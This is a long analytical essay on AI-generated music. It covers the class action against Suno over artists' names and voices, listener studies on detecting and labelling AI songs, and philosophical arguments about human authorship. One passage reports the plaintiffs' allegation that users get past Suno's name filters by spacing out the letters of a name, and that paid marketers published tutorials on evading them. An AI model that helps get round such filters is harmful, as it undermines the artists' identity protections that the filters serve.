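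The plaintiffs say they do not claim to own Americana or any other style. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* quotes them calling their claim "narrower and older than that", because it concerns the commercial use of a name and identity. The plaintiffs also argue that Warner's deal supports them, since a promise to ask artists before using their names and voices suggests that the recording licence alone does not cover those uses.

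A second group of claims relies on Illinois's biometric privacy law, which requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint. The plaintiffs allege that Suno measured and stored features of singers' voices, including pitch contours and breath dynamics. The law allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one, so a large class could make the claims expensive. The claims depend on whether those measurements can identify a singer, and the plaintiffs will probably need Suno's internal documents to prove that they can.

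### Suno's answer

Suno denies trading on anyone's name. In July it said that it did not use artist names as training metadata and that its filters blocked prompts containing them. The plaintiffs reply that users can get past the filters by putting spaces between the letters of a name, and that marketers Suno pays have published tutorials on avoiding the filters.

On 3 November, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, reports that Suno now explains its filter in more detail, saying it turns a name into descriptive tags, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock", and the music model never receives the name. Its lawyers compared this to a studio producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", which they consider free speech. They added that Congress had chosen not to protect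 styles, and that the plaintiffs were trying to get around that choice by creating "a shadow state law IP regime".

Translating names into tags could explain many of the examples. Reference books would connect Camper Van Beethoven with the late 1980s and the fiddle, so a language model could write those tags even if the music model had not been trained on the band's recordings. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with Suno's earlier statement that its filters block names, since a subscriber can still enter a name and get a suitable song.

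Someone could test the explanation by generating a hundred songs from a musician's name and another hundred from the tags alone, then asking listeners which ones sound like the musician. If listeners could not tell the two groups apart, the name would be shorthand for a genre. The case against Suno would be much stronger if they kept recognizing Buddy Guy's voice in the first group. The plaintiffs' selected examples cannot show which is true because they include no songs made from tags alone.

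### The new claims about v6

On 24 November the plaintiffs amended their complaint to cover v6. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that 16 more musicians and estates joined, including The Chicks, the techno producer Carl Craig and the estate of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón. Suno had argued that four people could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live, and the new plaintiffs come from ten more states.

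The next day Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of" the new complaint. This was probably a procedural step, because the plaintiffs had replaced the complaint that Suno wanted dismissed, and Suno can make the same arguments against the new one. No judge appears to have decided yet whether state publicity law covers what Suno does.

According to the amended complaint, v6 still responds to the plaintiffs' names, and entering "Franz Nicolay" produced folk-punk led by an accordion, Nicolay's instrument. *수노 v6 "라이선스 음악만 학습" 내세웠지만…이름 넣자 스타일 모방곡 나왔다는 주장* (송, 2026) reports that all three versions of v6 classified their songs for "Carl Craig" as Detroit techno, and that one description mentioned subtle jazz chords. Craig is known for mixing jazz into techno. A Suno spokesperson repeated that current models convert names into general musical characteristics.

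The example of Willie Colón is harder to explain that way. His name produced salsa with trombones, and Suno included the name itself, with its accent, in the lyrics. Tags such as "salsa" and "trombone" would not identify him, so some part of the system must have kept the name, even if the part that makes the audio never received it.

The v6 examples help the plaintiffs on only some points. If Suno trained v6 without any of Nicolay's recordings, the model has had little opportunity to learn his voice, and the accordion probably comes from a written description of him. That would weaken the claim that v6 contains his voice, but not the claim that Suno makes commercial use of his name. It would also show that a company can roughly imitate a musician without licensing any of their music.

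The musicians' case is therefore strongest on names and recognisable voices, and weakest for performers whose identity lies in how they play. Calle's saxophone playing and Craig's synthesiser playing are as personal to them as a voice is to a singer, but a judge may see only style if their names aren't used.

If the plaintiffs win, Suno would need performers' consent as well as a licence from their labels. The *Class Action Complaint* cites Udio as a company that has tried to get such consent, quoting an April 2026 news report that Udio's new service will use the voices and compositions of people who opt in, and will credit and pay them. Suno could also comply more cheaply by making its generator refuse every name, however the user spells it. Someone who wanted music like Nicolay's could then type "folk-punk with accordion", and Nicolay would receive nothing.

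## Blind listening tests and the effect of an AI label

AI songs can replace a musician's records only if listeners find them good enough. In most experiments, listeners who are not told who made the music do little better than chance at telling AI music from human music, and they like the two about equally. An AI label lowers their opinion of the music in some experiments, usually by a small amount, and makes no difference in others.

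### What it meant to fail Deezer's test

The most widely quoted result comes from an October 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos for the French streaming service Deezer. Deezer (2025) reported that 9,000 adults in eight countries heard two AI songs and one human one, and that 97% could not tell the difference. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three were rock and that the human song came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

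O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that participants had to say which of the three songs, if any, were fully AI-generated, and that anyone who got even one wrong failed. A listener who judged two songs correctly therefore counted the same as one who judged none correctly. Someone who tossed a coin for each song would pass with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, so if everyone guessed this way, about 87.5% would fail.

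The actual pass rate of 3% is well below 12.5%, but listeners could score this low without hearing any difference between the AI and human songs. Suppose a listener hears no difference and calls each song AI with probability q. She passes if she answers "AI" for both AI songs and "human" for the other, which has a probability of q² × (1 − q).

| How someone who hears no difference answers | Chance of passing |
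|---|---|
| Calls two songs in three AI | 14.8% |
| Tosses a coin for each song | 12.5% |
| Picks equally among "AI", "human" and "don't know" | 3.7% |
| Calls one song in five AI | 3.2% |

People who assume that most songs are made by humans would produce almost exactly Deezer's result. A "don't know" option might also produce it, but Deezer's announcement does not list the answer options.

The choice of songs also matters. O'Brien played the same three songs to ten people, and one of them passed. Their answers for individual songs were right 43% of the time. Several told him that one song was so bad, and so obviously AI, that they suspected a trap and called it real. Deezer tested many people but used only three songs, one of them 55 years old. Its test shows that people could not reliably sort those three, but it does not give an error rate for AI music in general.

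### Similar songs are easier to tell apart

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They used AI songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit up to February 2025, and human songs by independent artists from a collection other researchers gathered in 2019, before Suno existed. Each listener heard four pairs, each containing one AI song and one human song. For each pair, listeners could identify the first song, the second, both or neither as AI, or say they could not tell.

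Two of the four pairs were random. In the other two, the songs shared a genre and software had rated their sound as very similar. A fifth pair, which helped the researchers exclude inattentive listeners, set Beethoven's Fifth Symphony beside an AI song identified as non-human in its first line. The researchers analysed answers from 308 listeners.

When listeners named one song as AI, they were right 53% of the time on random pairs, which is no better than chance, 66% on similar pairs, and 75% on similar pairs with lyrics. These rates exclude the 43% of answers in which listeners chose both songs, neither or "cannot tell". Counting every answer, listeners picked out the AI song about a third of the time.

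Similar songs are easier to tell apart, probably because listeners can concentrate on comparing the voices and the production, while a metal song and a dance track differ in so many ways that the signs of AI get lost. The listeners' comments fit this explanation, as they were most often about vocals and lyrics. Listeners who concentrated on vocal or technical details did better, as did younger people, people who already knew about AI music services, and people who had played an instrument for more than ten years.

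The advantage for similar pairs is less certain than it appears from the percentages, because the study used only ten such pairs. When Figueiredo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each pair and the listeners' backgrounds, the p-value was 0.10, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if similarity made no difference. People using a streaming service have no matching song to compare and are not looking for AI, so their ability to notice it is probably closer to the result for random pairs.

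Musically trained listeners cannot always tell whether music was made by AI. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, tested 71 musically trained people on short melodies by AI, humans, or both together. The listeners' guesses were only very weakly related to the melodies' true origin.

Listeners can also have a mistaken idea of what AI sounds like. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), Kimaya Lecamwasam of the MIT Media Lab and Tishya Ray Chaudhuri of Myndstream, a wellness-music company, compared Suno's instrumental music with pieces by Myndstream's composers. They report that 80% of participants took the calm human piece for AI and 77% took the calm AI piece for human. People who heard no difference would have been right about half the time, so these listeners must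 have heard a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Newer generators make the task harder. *Melody or Machine* (2025) used a website where people heard two songs without knowing their origin and voted for one, then converted the votes into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Udio songs made for the project scored 1,093, against 887 for Udio songs from an earlier collection. On the usual Elo scale, the newer songs would beat the earlier ones about 77% of the time. Songs from several generators, including Udio, also scored higher for realism than the human songs. All these tests used generators older than Suno's v6, so they probably overstate how well people would do today.

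### What people like when they do not know

In 2024, Jana Friedrichsen, Julia Schwarz and Michel Clement ran one of the larger experiments on preference, with 1,248 German speakers who regularly listened to pop or electronic dance music. They varied whether the song was human-made or AI-generated and whether the listener knew which it was. Their paper, *When Music is Made by AI* (2026), reports that listeners who did not know slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay as much for them as for the human ones. An earlier experiment that Figueiredo and colleagues describe also found a general preference for AI songs over songs by independent artists.

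This is good evidence for the AI companies' claim that people enjoy their music for its sound. What it shows about the threat to human musicians depends on which human songs the researchers used. An AI song that beats an unknown artist's recording may still lose to a hit, and a blind test excludes what fans know about the performer. The comparison with independent artists is most relevant to musicians who depend on listeners finding them by chance, such as through a playlist.

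He and Sun (2026) reviewed 18 listener studies in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*. In one study, 32 fans of progressive metal generally preferred the human compositions, though some selected AI excerpts came close on particular qualities. In another, 101 listeners had difficulty telling AI-generated Japanese pop from human-made pop, but found the human songs more emotionally intense. This suggests that people can respond to a difference they cannot identify, although the excerpts were different pieces of music and the human songs may simply have been better.

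Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri found a similar split between liking a piece and finding it useful. Their 152 participants preferred the AI music in 51% of their choices and the human music in 43%, but they rated the human music more effective at calming or energising them in 59% and the AI music in only 34%. Of the 34 people who preferred the calm AI piece, 32 thought a human had composed it, which may partly explain their preference.

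### The same music with a different label

To measure the effect of an AI label, researchers play everyone the same music and change only what they say about its origin. Any difference in the ratings must come from the label. Asking people which songs they think are AI-generated does not work as well, because a listener who dislikes a song may decide for that reason that a machine made it.

Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played instrumentals from the AI generators Suno and Stable Audio to 178 people. They told one group that the music was by AI and another that it came from film soundtracks. A third group expected a mixture of AI and human music and had to guess which was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for liking was 3.18 in the soundtrack group, 2.88 in the AI group and 2.87 in the guessing group.

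The third group's score could mean that suspicion lowers ratings as much as a label does. But the word "soundtrack" may have raised the other score instead, since it suggests professional work and brings a film to mind. No group was explicitly told that a human had composed all the music.

When Stammer and colleagues allowed for listeners' personalities, tastes and attitudes to AI, the gap shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.43, which includes both zero and the original gap, so the estimate is too imprecise to support their conclusion that attitudes to AI largely explained the effect. The quality of the generator mattered more than the label, with Suno's tracks scoring 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's.

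In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played eight one-minute piano clips to 300 American adults. Four were by human composers, including Beethoven and Mozart, and four were by AIVA, an AI composition program that had used the human pieces as models. While each clip played, the screen showed "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and the label was false half the time.

Listeners imagined a story during 57% of the clips labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI. They also found the stories slightly less engaging under the AI label, rating them 3.23 rather than 3.42 on a six-point scale, a difference of about a sixth of the typical variation between listeners. Whether Beethoven or a program had actually written these clips made no detectable difference. The label may affect songs with singers differently, because a voice gives listeners a person to imagine regardless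 of the label.

Other experiments found no penalty. Before their study of pop and dance listeners, Friedrichsen and her colleagues tested electronic dance music on 425 people, and the AI label did not lower their ratings. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* describes an experiment with eight AI-generated pop songs, each credited at random to a human name, such as Victoria Moore, or an AI-sounding one, such as TuneSoft. The 64 listeners did not generally rate songs lower when they carried the AI label, and reported more positive emotion in response to them. A sample that small could easily miss an effect as large as the one Wu and Holmes found, but the result makes a large and universal dislike of AI pop unlikely.

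Genre may explain part of the disagreement. In *AI composer bias* (2022), Shank and colleagues found that listeners liked classical excerpts less under an AI label, but the label had little or no effect for electronic music. Friedrichsen and colleagues saw the same contrast between pop and dance music in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), with pop listeners accounting for most of the label effect in their larger experiment. People already expect machines in electronic music, so the label may bother them less there. Stammer and colleagues found no difference between genres, but they had too few tracks in each to detect a moderate one.

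#### Less enjoyment or an objection to AI?

A listener may give a lower rating because she enjoyed the music less, or as a protest even though she enjoyed it just as much. Some of the comments Stammer and colleagues collected were clearly protests. One participant objected that AI music "undermines and abuses artists", a complaint unrelated to how it sounds.

Wu and Holmes's results are harder to explain as protest, because few people would protest against AI by claiming not to have imagined a story. Their listeners also sensed less intention to communicate in the clips labelled AI, which may be why they imagined fewer stories. Another experiment in He and Sun's review, with samples of 50 and 372, measured bodily reactions as well as opinions. Listeners who believed AI had made the music reported weaker emotions and showed less activity in the part of the nervous system that calms the body.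 The effects were stronger among people who thought only humans could be creative.

For at least some listeners, then, believing that a person made the music is part of the experience of hearing it. Experiments like these cannot settle the philosophical question of whether these listeners are right to value that.

### Paying, replaying and sharing

Listeners can rate a song highly without buying it or playing it again, but musicians' income depends on what listeners do. When Friedrichsen and her colleagues told people that a song was AI-generated, they were less willing to pay for it and less interested in hearing it again. This is the best experimental support for musicians who want compulsory labels, because it suggests that hiding a song's origin helps AI music compete.

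Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe of the University of Dayton found a different pattern in *Liking Without Endorsing*. According to the university's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026), 88% of people said they preferred human-made music when asked in general. After listening for 60 seconds, people rated an AI-generated song just as highly when it was labeled AI as when it was labeled human, but they were still 15–25% less willing to endorse AI music, for example by replaying it, exploring the artist's other work or sharing it. Poe said that listeners like the music but don't want to be seen liking it.

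Embarrassment explains a reluctance to share a song better than a reluctance to replay it, since listeners can replay it in private. Both matter for income, because a replay earns another royalty and a recommendation brings new listeners. If the result holds outside the laboratory, an act whose songs are labeled as AI-generated could get good reviews from listeners and still struggle to build a following. Background music would lose less, since few people share the piano playlists they study to.

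People may still act differently from how they say they would. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI. People rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to give up as much money and do as much work to finish it. The gap may or may not be the same for songs, since Edelblum and Poe did not find their own pattern again when they repeated a test with poetry.

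None of these music experiments followed people's ordinary listening. A streaming service could do so by showing an AI label to a random half of its users and counting how often each half skips, saves and replays the same tracks. Deezer has labelled AI tracks since June 2025, but it also keeps them out of its recommendations, so if their plays fell, nobody could tell how much of the fall the label caused.

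### What people tell pollsters

People are more hostile to AI music in surveys than in listening experiments. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports the second Deezer poll, published in November 2026, which again covered 9,000 people in eight countries. Of those surveyed, 80% agreed that services should clearly label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and 69% believed that fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods. The second figure was 70% a year earlier, so it hardly changed even though AI songs became far more common.

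People distinguish between AI as a tool and AI as a replacement. In the poll, 45% of respondents found it acceptable for their favourite artists to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54% found it unacceptable for them to use it to create a whole track with little human involvement. In Brazil, 61% agreed that AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% overall. In the United States, agreement fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%.

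Luminate, an entertainment data company, found a similar decline. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* reports that net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, with an especially notable drop among young listeners. Net interest is the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. About a third of those surveyed were indifferent. If that third applies to the same question, roughly 43% were negative and 23% positive in November, so the negative group was the largest but not a majority.

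Respondents disliked the use of AI to make new songs in the style or sound of an existing artist more than they disliked other uses. Isbell and the other musicians accuse Suno of selling something close to this. The dislike is also bad news for the record companies, whose licensing deals depend partly on fans wanting to remix and alter songs by artists they know.

Saying you want a label takes no effort, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how many people would act on one. In Deezer's 2025 poll, 45% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, but 66% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. A year later the figures were 41% and 61%. Wendel (2026) announced in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that, before the end of 2026, Deezer would add a switch for excluding AI music from searches. The number of people who use it will be better evidence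 of how listeners behave than these poll answers.

### AI songs in people's own playlists

In the survey reported in Deezer's 2026 announcement, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October, nearly 57% already had at least one such track in their libraries.

The 74% and 57% figures describe different groups of people. Ipsos questioned ordinary streaming users in eight countries, while Deezer scanned the libraries of people who had just changed services. New subscribers who bring their playlists with them may have larger collections than most, and some may have chosen Deezer because they were worried about AI. If both figures described the same group, at least 31% of its members would be wrong about their own playlists, because the two add up to 131%.

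One track is also a low threshold. If every new subscriber brought 1,000 songs and about one song in 1,200 were AI-generated, spread at random, 57% of the libraries would contain at least one. The finding is therefore compatible with AI music making up less than 0.1% of the songs people save.

A small error rate in the detector could have a large effect for the same reason. If it wrongly flagged one human song in 1,000, 63% of libraries with no AI music would appear to contain some. At one error in 10,000, about 10% would. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 automatic detectors on more than 361,000 tracks, including songs from ten generators and versions altered by compression or deliberate tampering, and found both strengths and vulnerabilities.

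Deezer has a commercial interest in these results, since it licenses its detection technology and advertises itself as the service that labels AI music. This doesn't mean the count is wrong, but an independent check would be useful. It would also help to ask new subscribers what they think is in their playlists before scanning the playlists, and to report how often they play the tracks that the detector flags.

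## Computer-made Bach, Nick Cave's letter and the worth of human authorship

Some listeners enjoy a piece less once they believe a machine made it. They may be responding to something that matters, or they may be prejudiced. Philosophers argued over a similar question about forged paintings long before most people had heard music composed by a computer. Two later cases raise the question for music: a program whose imitation of Bach fooled a concert audience in 1997, and a letter by the songwriter Nick Cave about lyrics that ChatGPT wrote in his style.

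### How EMI took Mozart apart

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began work on EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence) in 1981. He was stuck on an opera commission at the time, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *David Howell Cope*. He told Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, that he wanted a program to suggest music in his own style so that he could disagree with it and write something else. But he couldn't say what his style was, so he decided to work out what style is in general, practising on Bach and other composers.

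Cope's *Recombinant Music* (1991) starts from a parlour game attributed to Mozart. For each of 16 bars, the player throws two dice to choose one of 11 alternatives. This allows 11¹⁶, or about 46 quadrillion, different pieces, and they all sound passable because the composer wrote the alternatives to fit together. Mozart's sonatas were harder to recombine, and when Cope cut two of them into single beats and shuffled the beats, he got gibberish.

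EMI therefore looks first for short patterns that recur across a composer's works, which Cope called signatures. He gives the example of two bars from a Mozart sonata that share fewer than half their pitches, although a listener easily hears one as a variation of the other. EMI finds the resemblance by converting each melody into the distances between successive notes, counted in semitones:

First bar: 0, −1, +1, +4, −3, +1

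Second bar: 0, −1, +1, +3, −2, +1

Each number differs from the one below it by at most one. If Cope tells the program to ignore differences of a semitone, it treats the two bars as the same pattern. A stricter setting would miss real signatures, and a looser one would pick up patterns that do not identify the composer.

EMI keeps each signature whole and in its original position, usually near the end of a phrase. It sorts the remaining fragments by harmonic function, such as whether a fragment rests on the home chord or on the chord that leads back to it. Then it copies the order of functions from one real piece and fills each place with a fragment with the same function, possibly from a different piece. Finally, it shifts notes up or down so that the new melody moves in small steps, as Mozart's usually did. Cope chose the source works, and for one Mozart imitation he also prescribed which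 phrases would repeat.

### The Oregon concert and Hofstadter's alarm

In October 1997 the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces at the University of Oregon, one by Bach, one by the computer program EMI and one by her husband Steven Larson, who taught music theory there. Johnson (1997), in *Silicon Bach*, reported that the audience thought EMI's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer.

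A single vote on three pieces proves little, since an audience that was guessing would pick EMI's as the Bach one time in three. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who presided at the concert, ran similar tests at many of his lectures, and writes in *Sounds Like Bach* that usually about two-thirds of the audience recognised the real Bach. If they were choosing between two answers, we would expect that result when a third of them could hear the difference and everyone else guessed. Training did not always help, as nearly all the composition and theory teachers at the Eastman School of Music took EMI's imitation of a Chopin mazurka for real Chopin.

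In Oregon, though, Kerner played all three pieces. EMI produced only scores. On its first album, a computer-controlled piano played them, and Garcia reports that the first three reviews criticized the stiff sound. Kerner added phrasing and touch that the program had not supplied, so the concert tested whether a machine could compose, but not whether it could perform, as Suno does.

Hofstadter argued in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a machine would have to live and feel before it could write music like the great composers'. In 1995 he played through EMI's mazurka at his own piano and was shaken because it seemed to express something. He feared that Chopin, music itself or the human mind might be shallower than he had thought.

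None of the three follows from a good imitation. An actor can weep convincingly without being sad, and that does not make anyone else's grief shallow. EMI also took its material from Chopin, so some of the feeling Hofstadter heard may have been Chopin's own. Hofstadter found only slight comfort in this, because if a program can rearrange a composer's phrases into something moving, perhaps music consists mostly of stock phrases. He had a better reason for doubt from listening to EMI. He told Johnson that three seconds of it sounded like Bach, but that after 20 or 30 it was like hearing random lines from a Keats sonnet. EMI was better at joining fragments than at giving a whole piece direction.

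Cope was less troubled. People who thought a human had composed EMI's music described the emotions it stirred in them, but when he told them a computer had composed it, they would not admit to having been moved. He concluded that the meaning of a piece lies largely in the listener. Yet in about 2004 he switched EMI off, keeping 11,000 pieces. *David Cope and Emily* (2010), a reprinted newspaper interview, explains that he could get thousands of sonatas by pushing a button, and that he had come to think a composer's death helps people make sense of the work. Even Cope seems to have thought that listeners need more than the sound.

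### Nick Cave and the songwriter's struggle

A fan sent Nick Cave ChatGPT lyrics in his style, with a chorus built from opposites such as sinner and saint. Cave (2023) replied in *Issue #218 / January 2023* of his newsletter that the song "sucks". A better program could have met that complaint, but he added that even a song nobody could tell from an original would be a kind of burlesque, because songs come out of suffering and "data doesn't suffer". In his view, ChatGPT has endured nothing and has no limits to strain against. He also argued that a great song breaks with what its writer has done before, so copying a songwriter's style is the opposite of songwriting.

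Cave has since given up the complaint about quality. In 2025 he asked Suno for a dark, slow, gothic song about a banana. *Is the vibe now shifting around AI?* quotes him as saying that the result, "The Dying Peel", was bland but had a good chorus and understood the joke. That July, according to Noise11's *Nick Cave Rethinks AI* (2025), he wrote that an AI-made video for his song "Tupelo" had softened his view of AI as an artistic device. But in *Issue #359 / April 2026*, Cave (2026) still despairs of AI-generated songs, even though he expects them to become indistinguishable from human ones, "perhaps even superior". He writes that people value songs partly because they perceive in them the songwriter's struggle and her triumph over it.

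If two songs sound identical, however, listeners cannot hear struggle in only one of them. They must be relying on a belief that a person made the song. Cave's argument is stronger when put that way. A song about loss can console someone partly because another person went through a loss and made something of it, and no such person is behind a song generated from a one-line prompt. Blind listening tests cannot refute this argument, but it requires listeners to know where their songs come from.

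The struggle cannot be all that matters, since people also struggle over bad songs. People have also not always thought of composers as Cave does. *Originality and Artistic Expression*, a chapter of *Revealing Art*, connects the high value we place on originality with the Romantic idea of the artist, which came after Bach. Bach wrote much of his church music to a deadline. Cave could answer that working within such limits is also a struggle, but he would then be admiring the composer's achievement more than the suffering.

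### What a forged Vermeer has in common with a sped-up pianist

In *Artistic Crimes* (1979), the philosopher Denis Dutton puts achievement at the centre of his account of forgery. He begins with Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who resented the critics and forged a Vermeer to humiliate them. In 1937 a leading authority called it Vermeer's masterpiece. The painting was so profitable that van Meegeren kept quiet and painted more forgeries. He confessed only after the war, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to Hermann Göring.

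Van Meegeren's confession did not change the paint. The writer Arthur Koestler therefore held that the painting's origin had nothing to do with its aesthetic worth, and that someone who prefers a poor original to an excellent forgery is confused or a snob. The philosopher Alfred Lessing largely agreed. He thought a forgery lacked originality, but he counted this as a failing in the history of art, not in the picture's beauty. Their view implies that EMI's mazurka was just as good after Hofstadter learned its origin as before.

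Dutton answers with the example of a listener, Smith, who is thrilled by a pianist's speed and control on a new recording of Liszt. Then a friend tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. Smith's enthusiasm vanishes. Dutton thinks he is right to be disappointed, because no one had played with the speed and control he thought he was hearing.

For Dutton, every work of art is a performance in the sense that it shows how someone dealt with a problem. Schubert's song "Erlkönig" sets a poem by Goethe with three voices, one of them a terrified child's. A listener can enjoy the sound alone, as she might enjoy a piece of driftwood, but she appreciates more if she notices how Schubert gives the child's cries a shrill dissonance and moves into major keys without losing the menace. She might call driftwood graceful, but it would make no sense to call it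 witty. On this account, a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents the achievement.

Dutton does not object to machines. If everyone knew that engineers had changed the tempo, he writes, people would praise the tempo-engineering, which is a different achievement from playing the piano but not necessarily a lesser one. But difficulty matters, and he quotes the philosopher Kendall Walton's remark that making the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God, since it would be "too easy to be impressive". The same is true of a song that takes a minute and a short prompt. With EMI, the impressive achievement was the program, which took Cope years to develop, and generating a thousandth sonata at the push of a button added little to it.

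Dutton goes too far when he suggests that no informed lover of music ever listens only for the sound. Someone who plays quiet piano music while studying may not care whether it is anyone's achievement, and she is not making a mistake. Dutton shows that sound is not the only thing worth caring about in music, but not that everyone must care about the rest every time they listen.

Hofstadter and Cave want something more personal from music than achievement. Hofstadter had always taken pieces of music as "direct soul-to-soul messages". On that view, a song is a form of communication and loses part of its point if no person made it. Even a clumsy song by a friend can be such a message, while a brilliant chess problem can be an achievement without being one.

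### Four hard cases

Suppose a woman whose father has died listens every day to a song about a father's death, and then learns that a stranger generated it from one line of text. She had believed that the singer knew what she was going through, and there was no singer. Koestler would tell her that the song has not changed. He'd be right about the sound, and right that her comfort was real, but her disappointment is no more snobbish than that of a widow who learns that a friend's condolence letter was a form letter. She would have lost much less if the stranger had written the lyrics about his own father.

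People love old folk tunes without knowing who composed them, which seems to favour Koestler and does count against any theory that requires a biography. Dutton's theory does not require one, because he distinguishes between knowing a maker's name and knowing that there was a maker at all. We can know that someone carved a stone, rather than a stream wearing it smooth, without knowing who carved it. If a scholar proved that a favourite ballad was a fully AI-generated track that someone had planted in an archive last year, folk singers would surely care, even though the notes were the same, because they thought they were singing what earlier generations had sung. Yet if they kept singing it for a century and altered it as they went, it would be hard to deny that it had become a folk song.

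The hack songwriter is the most awkward case for defenders of human authorship. She is happily married and is writing her fifth break-up song of the week, to a formula, for money. If a song needs sincere feeling to have worth, hers fails, as do Suno's and a good deal of pop. If it needs only some human skill, hers passes, but the achievement is small and EMI's mazurka may well be the better piece of music. Her defender can rightly say that, unlike a program, she knows what a break-up is like and can choose a line because it is true, though this difference may leave little trace in a song written to order. Human authorship allows a song to be an achievement or a message, but does not guarantee that it is much of either.

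A musician might work on AI output for weeks, rewriting the words, cutting between versions and singing some parts again herself. On Dutton's account, a listener should judge what she decided and how well, not how long she worked. She may have achieved what a good producer or arranger does. She can also mean what the song expresses, much as a son who picks a hymn for his mother's funeral expresses something through a tune he did not write. Her share of the achievement grows with the number of musical decisions she makes, and only choosing among outputs gives her a small share. The songwriter David Rovics, who gives Suno his own lyrics, finds the result "as appalling as it is thrilling". Even after rejecting the first fifteen attempts at a song, he did not feel right taking credit for the music, because Suno seemed to be doing most of the work. The US Copyright Office reasons similarly about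 ownership, although Rovics was asking about credit.

### What musicians who use generators reply

Rovics has spent decades writing lyrics and finding music for them, but many people can only write the lyrics. Contrary Research's *Suno*, a profile for investors, describes the service as removing the barrier to making music for casual users. A poet who cannot sing can hear her words as a song, and so can a man whose hands no longer let him play the guitar or a teenager who cannot pay for a studio. It is harsh to tell them that songs must come out of struggle, since they may have struggled a great deal and lacked only the means to set it to music.

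Cave is unlikely to be persuaded. In another letter, quoted in Laughing Squid's *Stephen Fry Reads Nick Cave's Letter Responding to Fans About ChatGPT*, he condemned a songwriter who used ChatGPT for lyrics because it was "faster and easier". But that songwriter could already write. Needham (2026), in *Nick Cave on AI tools for songwriters*, draws on her own experience to explain why that matters. AI feels magical to her when it does something she has struggled with, but using it feels like a loss when it does something she enjoys.

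The argument from access is therefore strongest for people who bring something of their own and could not otherwise finish it. It is weaker for someone who types "sad song" and accepts the result, because she is closer to a listener making a request than to a songwriter. The argument also concerns a song's value to its maker. A man who generates a birthday song for his daughter may give her great pleasure, but that doesn't mean strangers should admire the song or a streaming service should pay him for it.

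Cope's experience is a more direct answer to Cave. When he fed his own works into EMI, he noticed patterns he had missed, and realised that what he had taken for his own voice was partly that of the composer György Ligeti. He told Garcia that he changed his style as a result. Cave believes that a great songwriter goes beyond her known self. EMI helped Cope do this, though he still had to hear the problem and write the new music.

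Others compare AI with photography. Hayward (2026), in *When the Studio Lets the Algorithm In*, recalls that the painter Paul Delaroche declared painting dead in 1839, two decades before Monet painted his first landscape. He also quotes the composer John Supko, who wants AI to be a tool that works only with "extensive – and iterative – human intervention". Photography supports Dutton's point that new technology changes what counts as an achievement. But it is a less reassuring precedent for generated songs, because listeners often cannot tell them from recorded ones, while a photograph rarely passes for a painting.

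Some objections to Suno are about the company's conduct rather than AI music itself. Strohm, a writer who uses AI tools himself, wonders whether the real trouble is Suno's aggressive and probably illegal entry into the market. If he is right, a generator trained with permission would remove much of the grievance, though Cave's objection would remain.

### Bad music and false credit

People who dislike AI music often fail to separate the complaint that it is bad from the complaint that someone is passing it off as human. Listeners can settle the first by hearing each song, and Cave expects to lose that argument. The second is about honesty, and the deception is easier when the music is good.

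The pianist Joyce Hatto is the clearest musical example. Late in her life, critics marvelled at a long series of recordings released under her name. Caslon Analytics' *Forgery profile* quotes Dutton on how she seemed to become a new person for each composer. This was because other pianists had made the recordings. The playing was excellent and entirely human, so the only thing to object to was the credit.

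Cope, by contrast, titled one of EMI's albums *Classical Music Composed by Computer*, so its buyers could hardly complain that he had deceived them. Yet when he presented a "tenth sonata" by Prokofiev, who had died before completing one, Hofstadter thought the accompanying note came close to blasphemy, although it stated plainly that a computer had composed the piece. Honest labels would answer the charge of fraud, but not the objection that a machine should not be composing such music at all.

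Whether saying nothing about a track's AI origin counts as passing it off as human work depends on what listeners assume. Most people who hear a voice singing about heartbreak now assume it belongs to a real person, so an uploader who says nothing benefits from a false belief, and one who invents a singer with a photograph and a life story creates that belief. If listeners came to expect most study music to be AI-generated, saying nothing about a piano track would mislead fewer of them.

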